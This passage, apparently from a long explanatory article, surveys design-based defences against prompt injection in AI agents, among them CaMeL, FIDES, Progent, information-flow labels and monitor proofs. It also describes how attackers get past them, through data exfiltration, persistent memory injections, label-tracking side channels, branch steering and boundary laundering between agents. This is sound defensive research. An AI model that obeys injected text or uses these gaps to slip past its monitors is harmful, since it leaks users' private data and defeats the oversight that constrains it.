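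The attack nevertheless worked less often on Gemini by August. Google might have changed a filter or retrained the model, or an unrelated update might have caused the drop. Adversa called the technique new, but attackers have long disguised requests so that filters cannot read them. Whether this is a new kind of failure or a new instance of an old one depends on how finely one sorts attacks, a difficulty that also affects the Good-Turing estimate.

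Developers' own testing can find flaws in real systems too. Wallace and colleagues used GPT-Red to hijack an AI-powered vending machine that was in use. Google's security team expects to keep searching for flaws. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that prompt injection is not a problem one can solve and then move on from.

No published study appears to compare the share of real vulnerabilities that testing catches with the share that better design would have prevented. Such a study would be difficult because developers rarely publish the flaws they find before release, and flaws that good design prevents never appear in anyone's records. Outsiders found most of the public cases after release, so those cases make testing look worse than it is. These cases cannot be used to estimate how many similar flaws testers had already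 removed, or how many remain in products that nobody has examined as closely as Copilot.

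## How design can block prompt injection

The twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked relied on a model resisting hostile text or on software recognising it. Security engineers prefer to assume that some email will eventually fool the model, and to limit what a fooled model can do. Narisetty and colleagues call this an "out-of-band" defence because the controls sit outside the text that the model reads. They draw an analogy with old telephone networks, where callers could forge control tones because the tones travelled on the same channel as their voices. The industry later moved the signals to a separate channel.

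### An email that steals an account number

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a small example in which Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent looks up her account number, reads the email and shows her a summary. It can also fetch web pages, although this task does not require it.

An attacker wrote the email and included an instruction to fetch a page from the attacker's website, with Alice's account number in the page's address. If the model follows the instruction, the request delivers the number to the attacker's server. The agent then finishes its task, so Alice gets her summary and may never notice.

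Dongol shows that the agent is secure with either the inbox or the web tool alone, but leaks when it has both.

### Three ideas from the 1970s

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in 1975: a program should have only the permissions its job requires. Alice's agent needs the inbox for this task but not the web, so it should not have the web tool. It should not look up her account number either, unless the summary depends on it. But Alice may ask the same agent to search the web tomorrow, so someone or something has to set the permissions for each task.

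A reference monitor, which James Anderson described in 1972, is a trusted component that checks every action against a policy before the action takes effect. Anderson required that nothing bypass the monitor, that nobody be able to tamper with it, and that it be small enough to verify. In an agent, the model only produces text that names a tool and the details to use, and ordinary software then makes the call, so that software is a natural place for a monitor. In Alice's case, it could refuse requests to any website not on an approved list, without needing to understand the email. The list has to be right, though, since EchoLeak got around a rule of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

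Information-flow control, which Dorothy Denning formalised in 1976, labels data and keeps the labels attached as the data moves. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents. One kind of label lists who may read a piece of data. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, then only Bob and Carol may read a text that draws on both. Another kind lists who could have written the data. A text that draws on both documents gets every name from both lists, because anyone who wrote part of either document could have influenced the text.

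Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, use the labels in two rules:

1. The agent may take a consequential action only if the decision to take it, and the details it uses, come from trusted data.
2. The agent may send data through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel may read the data.

The request for the attacker's page breaks both rules, because a stranger's email led to it and the attacker is not a permitted reader of Alice's account number. Either rule alone would stop this attack, but neither covers every case. If the agent followed only the rule about readers, an email could still make it delete a file, because deletion sends no data to anyone. The rule about trusted decisions would, on its own, let the agent send data to people who aren't permitted to read it, but only when trusted instructions led it to do so. Costa and colleagues assume that such a disclosure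 is intentional.

The rules become a problem once the model has read the email. Nobody can reliably trace which parts of a prompt influenced which parts of the answer, so the cautious choice is to treat everything the model writes from then on as untrusted. If Alice asks the agent to summarise the email and send the summary to Bob, the agent can read the email but is then barred from sending anything. Costa and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on AgentDojo and found that when they applied the rules to the whole conversation, the share of Slack tasks the agent completed fell from 93 to 20 percent.

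### Keeping the planner away from the email

In 2023 Simon Willison proposed getting around this problem by dividing the work between two models. A planning model can use tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary software passes data between the two.

Suppose Alice wants the summary sent to Bob. The agent would work as follows:

1. The planning model asks for the email. The software stores the email in a variable, which is a named place in memory, and gives the planning model only the name.
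2. The planning model asks for a summary of whatever is in that variable. The quarantined model writes one, and the software stores it in another variable.
3. The planning model asks the software to send the contents of the new variable to Bob.

The planning model made all of these choices from Alice's request alone. The attacker's instruction reached the quarantined model, which cannot fetch a page. The quarantined model also had no access to the account number, so it could not have put the number in the summary.

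The attacker can still affect what the summary contains. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the quarantined model produce an empty summary. The problem is more serious when the quarantined model also receives private data. Suppose Alice asks for a reply to the email that draws on her account records. The quarantined model then receives the records and the email together, and an instruction in the email can make it copy her account number into the reply. The planning model sends the reply to the attacker, as planned. Dongol proves that an agent of this kind leaks, even though the injection added no tool call.

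### How CaMeL runs a task

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025, adds labels to the two-model pattern. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain its workings in some detail. The account number again makes a useful example. Suppose Alice asks the agent to find her accountant's address in today's email and send the accountant her account number. The planning model might write this plan:

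```
email = read_latest_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the accountant's address", email)
number = look_up_account_number()
send_email(to=address, body=number)
```

The system then handles the task in five steps:

1. The planning model writes the whole plan as a program before anyone opens the email. It uses a restricted form of the programming language Python, without features such as open-ended loops.
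2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. Only the interpreter can call tools.
3. When the program needs something from the email, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model, which has to return a value of a specified type. Here the type is an email address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and permitted readers. The label on the address records that it came from the email.
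5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that takes the tool, the details of the call and their labels. The function allows or denies the call and gives a reason.

An instruction in the email cannot add a line to this program, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of the accountant's. The two-model pattern alone would not prevent the theft, because the plan requires sending the account number to whatever address the quarantined model returns. CaMeL's policy can stop it, since the label shows that the address came from an email and the attacker is not a permitted reader of the account number.

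The policy would also stop the message if the address were genuine, because the genuine address arrives by the same route. Alice would have to supply or confirm the address herself. Because the policy works without any check of whether the email is honest, it cannot exempt honest emails.

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent, and that no injection within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. On these figures, a company would give up about one in twelve of the tasks its agent could otherwise complete, and pay nearly three times as much to run it. The loss can be greater where policies are strict. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information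 Flow* that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved its success on the benchmark's banking tasks.

Writing the plan as a program also lets software check it before it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues translate each plan into a diagram of its possible states and use a model checker, a tool that examines every path through the diagram. One of their rules forbids sending direct messages to untrusted recipients. With a similar rule for email, the checker would reject the plan above before the agent opened anything, and would return the offending path so that the planning model could try again. The checker simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan, but this is acceptable as long as it accepts the plans its owner needs.

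### FIDES and Progent

CaMeL's planning model must write its program in advance, which is awkward when the next step depends on what an email contains. FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, chooses one step at a time. It hides a result in a variable only if showing the result would make the conversation less trusted or more secret. The planning model might therefore see when an email arrived but not its text.

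Sometimes the plan depends on the hidden text. Suppose Alice asks the agent to check her email for a meeting request and add any meeting to her calendar. The planning model can query the quarantined model for a yes or no answer on whether there is a request. An attacker can make the answer wrong, but a yes or no is too short to carry an instruction. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model stores the meeting details in a variable, and the planning model passes the variable to the calendar without access to its contents. A policy has to permit this exception explicitly.

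Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with one of AgentDojo's strongest fixed attacks. By their count, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks switched off, and none with the checks on. Hiding text from the planning model therefore prevented most of the attacks, but the policy checks were needed to stop the rest. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successes with the checks on. The researchers inspected these and discounted any in which the checks had blocked the call, the policy permitted the action, or the attack had changed some text without changing what the agent did. The zero therefore means that no attack broke the stated rules, though some may have had other effects.

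FIDES also recovered some of the usefulness lost with the simpler labelling. With the checks on, it completed 48 percent of the Slack tasks, compared with 20 percent for the simpler version. On travel tasks it did worse than the simpler version, at 41 percent against 73, because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES reached 68 percent. The team left the yes-or-no answers out of these tests.

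*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on least privilege. It describes a monitor whose policy is a list of rules about tools and the details of each call, such as "Slack messages may go only to Alice". By default, the monitor blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything untrusted. For Alice's summary, the policy might allow the agent to read one email and nothing else.

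Some tasks need more permissions as they go along. If Alice asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that a colleague has emailed her, nobody can know which tools it needs until it has read the list. Progent therefore lets the language model propose changes to the policy. That model reads untrusted text and could itself be fooled, so separate software compares the policies. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

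A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that it allows nothing the old one did not. The software uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical formulas can be true, to look for a call that P′ allows and P forbids. If it finds one, the change needs approval. An email could persuade the model to propose access to the web, but it could not make the change take effect unnoticed.

In Shi and colleagues' tests, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on another benchmark, ASB, while the agents completed about as many tasks as before. The tests automatically approved every expansion, to imitate a careless user, so the results reflect how well the language model wrote the rules rather than the guarantee that permissions cannot grow without approval. The first policy alone reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5 percent. When a person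 reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6 percent of the changes were expansions, so the reviewer would have had few to check.

Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed. Progent also cannot stop attacks that need only the permissions the task requires, such as when text on a web page leads a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product. But it is easier to adopt than CaMeL or FIDES because developers can place it between an existing agent and its tools without changing the agent's internal design.

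### What a proof adds

AgentDojo's 36 attack goals cannot cover every email that an attacker might write. But the designers of a monitor can prove that no such email will succeed, provided that the system meets certain assumptions. They don't have to predict what the model will do, because they prove that the monitor contains the effects of anything a fooled model might do.

Anyone trying to prove that a design is secure first needs to define the property they are proving. The classic one is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982. For secrets, it means that nothing an outsider sees depends on the secret. A similar property protects trusted results from untrusted data. CaMeL has no comparable theorem, and Garby and colleagues found ways for information to bypass its labels. They designed a small programming language for agents and used the proof checker Lean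 to prove a form of noninterference for every program in it. In that language, someone who controls only untrusted inputs cannot influence a result labelled as trusted, except by affecting whether the program finishes.

Dongol argues that noninterference is too strict for many useful agents. Suppose Alice has authorised an assistant to send her availability to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker can ask too, and the reply will depend on Alice's private calendar. The assistant then violates noninterference even though it is working as intended. A policy could list the permitted disclosures, but every task would need its own policy.

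Dongol's alternative, relative security, compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never obeys instructions in untrusted text. Dongol adapted the idea from research on Spectre, a class of processor flaws. That research compares a processor that runs instructions ahead of time with one that runs them in order.

Applying the definition to Alice's summary means running the agent twice on the same emails, each time with a different possible account number. If the attacker sees different things in the two runs, the agent has leaked something that distinguishes the numbers. The agent is relatively secure if, for every such leak, some set of emails would have let the attacker distinguish the same two numbers by watching the reference agent.

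The undefended summariser fails because, after an injection, the attacker receives a different account number in each run. The reference agent never fetches a page for this task, so no email would make it reveal anything. If the monitor removes the web tool when the agent reads the email, the attacker sees nothing in either run, and the agent is secure.

The meeting assistant passes if an injection makes it send Alice's calendar, because a genuine meeting request would also reveal it, but fails if the injection makes it include a password reset code, because no genuine meeting request would reveal one.

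The definition can be too lenient. For example, a plan might let anyone email a guess at Alice's PIN and reply only whether the guess is right. If an injection makes the agent send the whole PIN, the agent still counts as relatively secure, because the attacker could already have told any two PINs apart by guessing one of them. Yet one email now reveals what might otherwise have taken thousands of guesses. Dongol also defines a stricter version that rejects this agent by requiring that the emails sent to the reference agent not depend on the secret.

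### The theorem on revoking tools

Dongol's main theorem is about a monitor that takes tools away when the agent first reads untrusted content. If the monitor revokes every tool that an injected instruction could call, and never gives any of them back, then every plan is relatively secure, in the stricter sense as well. This holds for any wording of the email and any choice of which instructions the model obeys, under the following conditions:

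- Each injected instruction causes a single tool call. An injection that can also overwrite the plan's variables needs a further safeguard, because the plan might later send out what the attacker put there.
- The times at which the model obeys do not depend on the secret or on the monitor's responses.
- The attacker sees the content and order of the messages that get out, but not their timing or the calls that the monitor refused. A difference in the number of messages does not by itself count as a leak.
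- The task comes to an end. The theorem also covers agents that run indefinitely, if the model cannot go on obeying injected instructions forever without returning to the plan.
- Trusted software runs the plan, and every tool call and every reading of untrusted content goes through the monitor.

The proof compares the agent with the reference agent step by step. Whenever the agent attempts an injected call, the monitor blocks it and the attacker sees nothing, while the reference agent waits. At every other step the two agents do the same thing under the same monitor, so the attacker's view is the same with either agent throughout. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, helped write the proofs, and the proof checker Isabelle verified them.

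The theorem already allows for the most persuasive email possible, so a better attacker does not weaken it the way a stronger model overturned the statistical bound for Gemini 4 Argon. To get past the monitor, an attacker has to find a difference between the real system and the one in the theorem.

The theorem covers only leaks and does not guarantee that the agent remains useful. A monitor that refuses every call is relatively secure, so developers have to check separately that the agent can still do its job. Dongol applies the theorem to a reported attack on coding agents, in which a message on a public GitHub project made an agent publish private data through a pull request (a proposed change to the project's code). Revoking the agent's ability to open pull requests would have blocked the leak, but also any pull request the user wanted.

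### When to take the tools away

A plan can also give up a tool itself, by calling a lock that disables sending for the rest of the task. Dongol uses three versions of such a plan to show how much depends on the timing. Applied to Alice's agent, they look like this:

| Version | Order of steps | What an injected message could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Early lock | Lock, read the email, look up the account number | Nothing |
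| Middle lock | Read the email, lock, look up the account number | Anything already in the agent's memory |
| Late lock | Read the email, look up the account number, lock | The account number and anything in memory |

The late lock fails because the model may follow the email's instructions at any point after reading it, including between looking up the account number and locking. The middle version locks just before the lookup, which protects the account number. But the agent may still have other private data from an earlier session, and the model could send that as soon as it has read the email. Only the early lock leaves the model no chance to send private data after reading the email.

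An agent that handles email all day eventually needs its tools back. If the monitor returns them while the previous email is still in the model's context, the model can then follow instructions in that email. Dongol proves that the monitor can safely return the tools at the start of a new session if that session clears everything the model has kept from untrusted text.

That condition failed in an attack on ChatGPT that became public in September 2024. A document or web page got the chatbot to store an instruction in its long-term memory, which the software loaded into every later conversation, so starting a new one did not help. Each time, the instruction made ChatGPT display an image whose address contained the user's messages, and loading the image sent them to the attacker. In Dongol's model of the attack, the remedy is to treat the stored memory as untrusted, so that loading it revokes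 the tools, as reading a stranger's email does.

An agent that has read an email can still use a tool if Alice gives permission, but it matters exactly what she approves. Suppose she approves a reply, and the monitor treats this as permission to send any one message. If the model follows an injected instruction before the plan sends the reply, the attacker's message uses up her approval, and the monitor blocks the reply she wanted. Approving the exact recipient and text prevents this, because an injected message gets through only if it is identical to the one Alice approved. Even then, an attacker who can measure precisely when the message arrives may learn something from the timing.

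## Where the guarantees of design end

A security guarantee for an agent holds only under certain conditions. Designers may show, for example, that no email can add a step to the agent's plan, provided that the attacker has only the powers they assumed, the data are labeled correctly, the policy forbids the right actions and the code matches the design. Researchers have found ways for each of these conditions to fail, and most of those ways don't require an unusually persuasive email.

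### Harm without a forbidden action

Suppose Alice asks her agent to summarise a supplier's contract, and hidden text in the contract tells the model to leave out the cancellation fee. The agent reads the contract and shows Alice a summary, as planned, so the monitor has nothing to block, and Alice signs. Narisetty and colleagues point out that controls on actions do not stop an injection that only changes the text the agent produces, and that the CaMeL paper explicitly excludes such attacks from its goals.

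Defenders can reply that the attacker now has to fool Alice as well as the model, and she can still read the contract. This is an improvement over an agent that anyone can order to send out her files. But it helps less when people rely on summaries because they have no time for the originals.

Some tasks also require the agent to follow instructions in a document. In one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a text file and make the payment it describes. The attack replaces the file's contents with a request to pay the attacker, which might well have fooled a human clerk too. Both versions come from the same file, so they carry the same labels, and a policy based on labels has to allow both payments or neither. This was the only attack that succeeded against the agent Garby and colleagues built, and the CaMeL paper had excluded the same case from its threat model.

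The usual answer is to ask the user to confirm the payment. Narisetty and colleagues note that an attacker can then try to deceive the user, and that people tire of approving requests. Nobody has a principled account of which tasks of this kind can be made secure, which Narisetty and colleagues consider the deepest open problem in the area.

A plan can even let a document determine what the agent does. Another banking task tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two runs with CaMeL's policy checks switched off, the planning model wrote a loop with a branch for each tool, so that the file's instructions determined which tool was called. The attacker could therefore control the agent's actions without adding anything to the plan, and did so in these runs.

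### Wrong labels and wrong rules

These designs generally treat the user's message as trusted. Simon Willison, who proposed the two-model pattern, noted that an attacker might trick a user into pasting untrusted text. If Alice copies a stranger's troubleshooting guide into her request, the planning model treats the guide as if she had written it.

Developers can make similar mistakes. A developer might trust Alice's calendar because it belongs to her, but Dongol points out that it isn't a trusted source if outsiders can add invitations. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted. Garby and colleagues' language has the same default. A developer who forgets to label the output of a new tool therefore loses protection against that tool, even though the proof about the language is still correct.

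Treating unlabelled data as untrusted would be safer, but the agent would then refuse more legitimate tasks until somebody labelled the data. Defenders can also argue that labelling mistakes are easier to look for than malicious emails. An agent has a limited number of tools and data sources, and a developer can check them one by one.

Policies are harder to check in this way because a rule can work exactly as written and still permit too much, as the list of permitted web addresses in Microsoft 365 Copilot did. A rule can also forbid too much. Narisetty and colleagues cite the AgentDyn benchmark, which retested Progent and CaMeL on more open-ended tasks and found both unsuitable policies and unnecessary blocking.

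### Information that escapes through the code

A side channel is a route by which information leaks without appearing in any message that the policy checks. For example, an attacker might learn something from how long a program takes or whether it crashes. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the CaMeL paper demonstrates two working side channels against CaMeL itself. One used an indirect dependency between pieces of data, and the other used an error that the attacker could trigger. The CaMeL paper concludes that the system remains vulnerable to attacks of this type.

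Garby and colleagues found further gaps in how CaMeL tracks labels. One is a version of a problem that J. S. Fenton described in 1974. Suppose Alice's bank balance is secret, and a plan contains these lines:

```
low = True
rich = True
if balance > 10000: low = False
if low: rich = False
if rich: send_email(to=attacker, body="rich")
```

If the balance is above 10,000, the third line changes `low` and labels it secret. The fourth line then does nothing, so `rich` keeps its original value and public label, and the policy allows the email. If the balance is lower, the fourth line changes `rich`, and no email is sent. The attacker can therefore tell whether the balance is above 10,000 by whether the email arrives. CaMeL's interpreter updates a label only when it carries out an assignment, and here the information leaks through an assignment it skipped.

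An email cannot add these lines to CaMeL's plan. An attacker could exploit the gap only if the plan already contained similar lines, so the gap is more serious as a flaw in the guarantee than as a ready-made attack.

Another gap lies outside the interpreter. When a plan fails, ordinary Python code runs the planner again, and nothing tracks labels in that code. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit, and twenty bits are enough to identify a six-digit code.

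Defenders respond by proving properties of the code itself. The proof by Garby and colleagues covers the interpreter that calls the language model and rules out the gap in the example above. But it treats all tools and data sources as part of the program, whereas a real bank or mail server is outside it.

### What the policy checks cost

A guarantee is of little use if people switch it off to get their work done. Even when it stays on, fixing an agent's plan in advance, as CaMeL does, may not be enough to stop an attack. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, with nine attacks on each and three repetitions. In 97 of the 144 task-attack combinations, the attack needed a tool call or file read that no sensible plan for the task would contain, so fixing the plan was generally enough to stop it. In the other 47, the plan already contained what the attacker needed.

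These 47 combinations produced up to 141 runs for each model. With the MiMo-v2.5 model and the policy checks off, three of the 141 attacks on CaMeL succeeded. With the checks on, none succeeded, but CaMeL completed 18 of the 48 ordinary tasks instead of 34.

The team also tested an alternative called Randori, an agent written in their own language. It differs from CaMeL in two main ways:

- **Practice runs.** The planning model first tries its plan on an artificial copy of the bank account and files. If the plan fails, the error messages contain no text from an attacker, so the model can safely use them to correct the plan. Only the finished plan runs on real data.
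- **Endorsement.** The planning model can state in the plan that it will treat a particular untrusted value as trusted, such as the payee named in a file. It has to decide this before the agent reads the file.

The table combines both groups of attacks. Some of the CaMeL runs did not finish, so the totals differ.

| System | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
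| CaMeL, checks off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori, no endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | 26 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

Randori completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without its checks. Across three models, only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both of them forged payment requests. But Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, and endorsement permits the kind of flow that CaMeL's policy forbids, so part of Randori's advantage comes from a more permissive policy. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that nothing stops the planning model from endorsing too much. They proved, however, that endorsement cannot weaken the protection of secrets.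 A plan that endorses too much might act on a forged request, but the endorsement would not release data that the rules keep private.

Like CaMeL, the TypeGuard system becomes less useful when its policies are on. It completed 15 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks without its policies and 8 with them. CaMeL completed 7 with its policies on. According to the TypeGuard paper, many of the tasks involve flows that no secure policy would allow. If so, better engineering alone will not make those tasks possible to complete, and someone has to decide which risks to accept.

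Few attacks got through without the checks, but that doesn't show that the checks matter little, because the attacks were fixed in advance. An attacker who knew the checks were off could concentrate on the 47 combinations where the plan already contained the necessary calls.

### Agents that operate a screen

CaMeL was designed for agents that call tools with clear names, such as one for sending email. Some agents instead operate a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen and clicking. They normally look again after every click, which exposes them to any instructions on the screen.

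In January 2026, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues adapted CaMeL to computer-use agents. The planning model never sees the screen. It writes a plan before the agent starts, with branches for everything it expects might happen, such as a browser that is already open or a cookie notice. A quarantined model then looks at the screen and reports what is there, and ordinary software chooses the matching branch. These plans average 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four for CaMeL's AgentDojo plans.

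The team tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. On 109 tasks from the set for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the protected agent succeeded at 28 percent on its first try and at 57 percent in at least one of five tries. A user would benefit from the higher figure only with a way to identify the successful try.

The design prevents an attacker from adding actions to the plan, but not from influencing which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In their main example, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. Many plans include a step that finds the cookie notice and clicks on it, so an agent following its plan clicks on the advertisement and ends up on the attacker's website.

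A policy can check the recipient of an email, but a policy is much harder to write for a click at a given screen position, which might close a notice or delete a file. Foerster and colleagues therefore tried two other defences. One compared the screenshot with the web page's underlying code. It caught the fake notice when the code identified the frame as an advertisement, but missed it in another type of banner. The other defence used a second model to check the first. The second model struggled to tell fake notices from real ones without raising too many false alarms, and the team also got past it by slightly changing an advertisement's pixels.

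The plan still limits the damage. An attacker can exploit a routine step, such as closing a cookie notice, with one false report, but would need several that fit that particular plan to redirect a money transfer. The guarantee is narrower for screens than for email, because protection against corrupted data again depends on models detecting attacks.

### Agents that give orders to other agents

Companies increasingly divide a job among several agents, one of which takes the user's request and passes parts of it to specialists. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026) found that running CaMeL on every agent does not make such a group secure.

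Their example has a coordinating agent, an agent that reads a database and an agent that sends messages. The user asks for a summary of all job applicants to go to Julie on Slack. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database to email the same information to an outside address. The attack works as follows:

1. The database agent retrieves the records. Its planning model never sees them, so the planted instruction has no effect.
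2. The coordinating agent gets a summary from its quarantined model. Its planning model doesn't see the text either.
3. The coordinating agent puts the summary into a request to the messaging agent, "Send this summary to Julie via Slack", followed by the text.
4. The messaging agent treats the whole request as coming from its user. Its planning model reads the planted instruction and adds an email to the attacker.

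Each agent kept to a plan based on the request it received, but untrusted text became trusted when it passed from one agent to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that some request will expose the problem in any hierarchy of two or more such agents if the hierarchy has a tool that returns untrusted data and users can have the agents pass results to one another.

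The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request that one agent sends another into an instruction and a set of variables. Only the instruction reaches the receiving agent's planning model. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the variables keep their labels when they move between agents.

The team adapted AgentDojo for groups of agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. The last two figures differ little, but every attack that succeeded against the separately protected agents used boundary laundering. These attacks came from a benchmark designed for single agents, whereas an attacker who knew about the weakness could target it.

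CaMeL itself accounts for most of the drop in task completion. On a separate set of 112 industrial tasks, running CaMeL on each agent reduced the share completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. The total drop was smaller for the two strongest models, at about 14 points. Many tasks failed because they turned out, halfway through, to need a step that was missing from the plan.

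All these tests ran without security policies, so they measured only whether an attacker could change the plan. Multi-CaMeL also inherits the interpreter's problem with skipped assignments, so the code may sometimes fail to enforce the separation the design requires. The design covers only groups in which each agent takes instructions from one other agent. Groups that share a memory or talk freely among themselves would need a different one.

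### Agents with a command line

The least encouraging results come from Nguyen and colleagues, who tried versions of Progent and CaMeL on their INFUSE benchmark. The benchmark's agents have a single tool, the command line, which can do almost anything on the computer. Their Progent version broke each command into parts and checked them against a list of what the task needed. Their CaMeL version still fixed a policy from the user's request and used it to block certain commands, but it left out the interpreter and the quarantined model.

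The team tested two defences on five models, giving ten comparisons, each based on about 200 attacks. In nine of them, the attack success rate changed by between −3.5 and +8 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. In the tenth, Progent raised the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 6.5 to 27.1 percent. Progent also reduced the number of tasks completed by about two thirds or more on three of the four models for which the team measured task completion.

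Nguyen and colleagues limit their conclusion to their own command-line adaptations of CaMeL and Progent. The conclusion also warrants caution because none of the attacks in this part of the benchmark tried to steal data, which CaMeL's labels are particularly good at preventing. Several instead asked for a small change to a project file, such as an older version number for a software package, and an agent that is supposed to edit project files needs permission to make such changes.

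The scoring may also understate the benefit. A language model judged whether each attack succeeded, and it was told to count an agent as compromised if the agent adopted the attacker's goal. So a run could count as a success for the attacker even if the defence blocked the harmful command. The low starting rate for Sonnet 4.6 may be misleading too, because elsewhere in the benchmark its low rate came from runs that hit a spending limit before they finished.

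In the same experiment, MetaSecAlign, which trains the model to resist injections, reduced attack success from 25.8 to 11.5 percent on a small model and from 29.6 to 7.8 percent on a larger one. The experiment used fixed attacks, though, and MetaSecAlign had already failed against an adaptive search. The results suggest that least privilege is hard to apply to a tool as broad as the command line. They are weaker evidence that training is the stronger defence.

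### How well has anyone attacked these designs?

Designers of monitors have mostly tested them on fixed attacks, the method that had made the 12 defences look strong before they were broken in 2025. Narisetty and colleagues therefore retested Progent with an attack written specifically for it. The attack targeted Progent's most exposed part, the language model that proposes changes to the policy. It presented the malicious action as a routine step that someone had already authorised, to try to get the model to permit it.

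They used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on eight tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings, and ran the whole experiment three times. The figures are average attack success rates, except in the last row.

| Setting | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
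| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one overall. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the gentler wording, meant to fool the policy model, also made the agent less likely to obey. The attack's low success rate may therefore be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence. The workspace results don't show whether Progent helps, because the agent ignored the injections there even without it.

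Progent had already reported success rates of about 0.5 to 4.2 percent for adaptive attacks on the policy model, so the two sets of results agree. But a single hand-written template is a much weaker test than the automated searches that broke the earlier defences. Narisetty and colleagues also work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on the same principle as Progent. They do not claim that the principle is proven, and they list a stronger, optimised attack as future work.

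They also want to know whether an attacker can succeed using only actions the policy permits. The forged payment request and the fake cookie notice suggest that this is possible for some tasks. An attacker facing a good monitor has little reason to keep attempting forbidden calls and more reason to look for harmful uses of permitted ones.

### What to test in a designed system

A tester can check a monitor by replacing the model with a simple program that always obeys the attacker, then confirming that the monitor stops every call it should. The tester doesn't have to find an email that fools the model, because the design already assumes one exists. As with parameterised queries, a few tests can support a broad conclusion, because they only have to check that the system as built matches the design.

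Dongol's list of assumptions about deployment is a good guide to what such tests should cover. A tester could try to do the following:

- Reach a tool without going through the monitor, for instance by making the agent issue several calls at once.
- Get untrusted text into the model's context before the monitor has approved the read.
- Learn from outside that the monitor refused a request, perhaps through an error message.
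- Send data out when the agent displays its answer, for example by making it load an image.
- Carry an instruction from one session into the next.
- Write to a source that the system treats as trusted.

A failed proof can also supply a test. Dongol analysed 25 small example agents and, for the insecure ones, proved that a leak exists. For the late lock, which disables sending only after the agent has looked up Alice's account number, the proof identifies an email, two account numbers and a point at which the model follows the email's instructions. A developer can run the real agent once with each number, force the model to send at that point, and compare the messages it sends. If the messages differ, the agent leaks. After the developer moves the lock to before the email, the same test should find no difference.

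Tests built from a list of assumptions won't find one that the list omits. CaMeL's designers considered one agent and its tools, and no test of that arrangement would have revealed boundary laundering. Peters-Gill and colleagues found it by connecting several agents and attacking the whole group.

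## Jailbreak safeguards and why their strength is measured by testing

Alice wants her agent to ignore instructions from strangers, and a monitor can judge the agent's actions against her request. But in a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. There is no trusted instruction to separate from untrusted data, so labels don't help.

The software also has to judge what a text means, rather than check an action such as sending an email. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic safeguard whose rules, for example, permit explaining high-school chemistry but forbid explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A chemist can usually tell the two apart, but nobody has found a simple rule that lets ordinary software do so in every language and wording.

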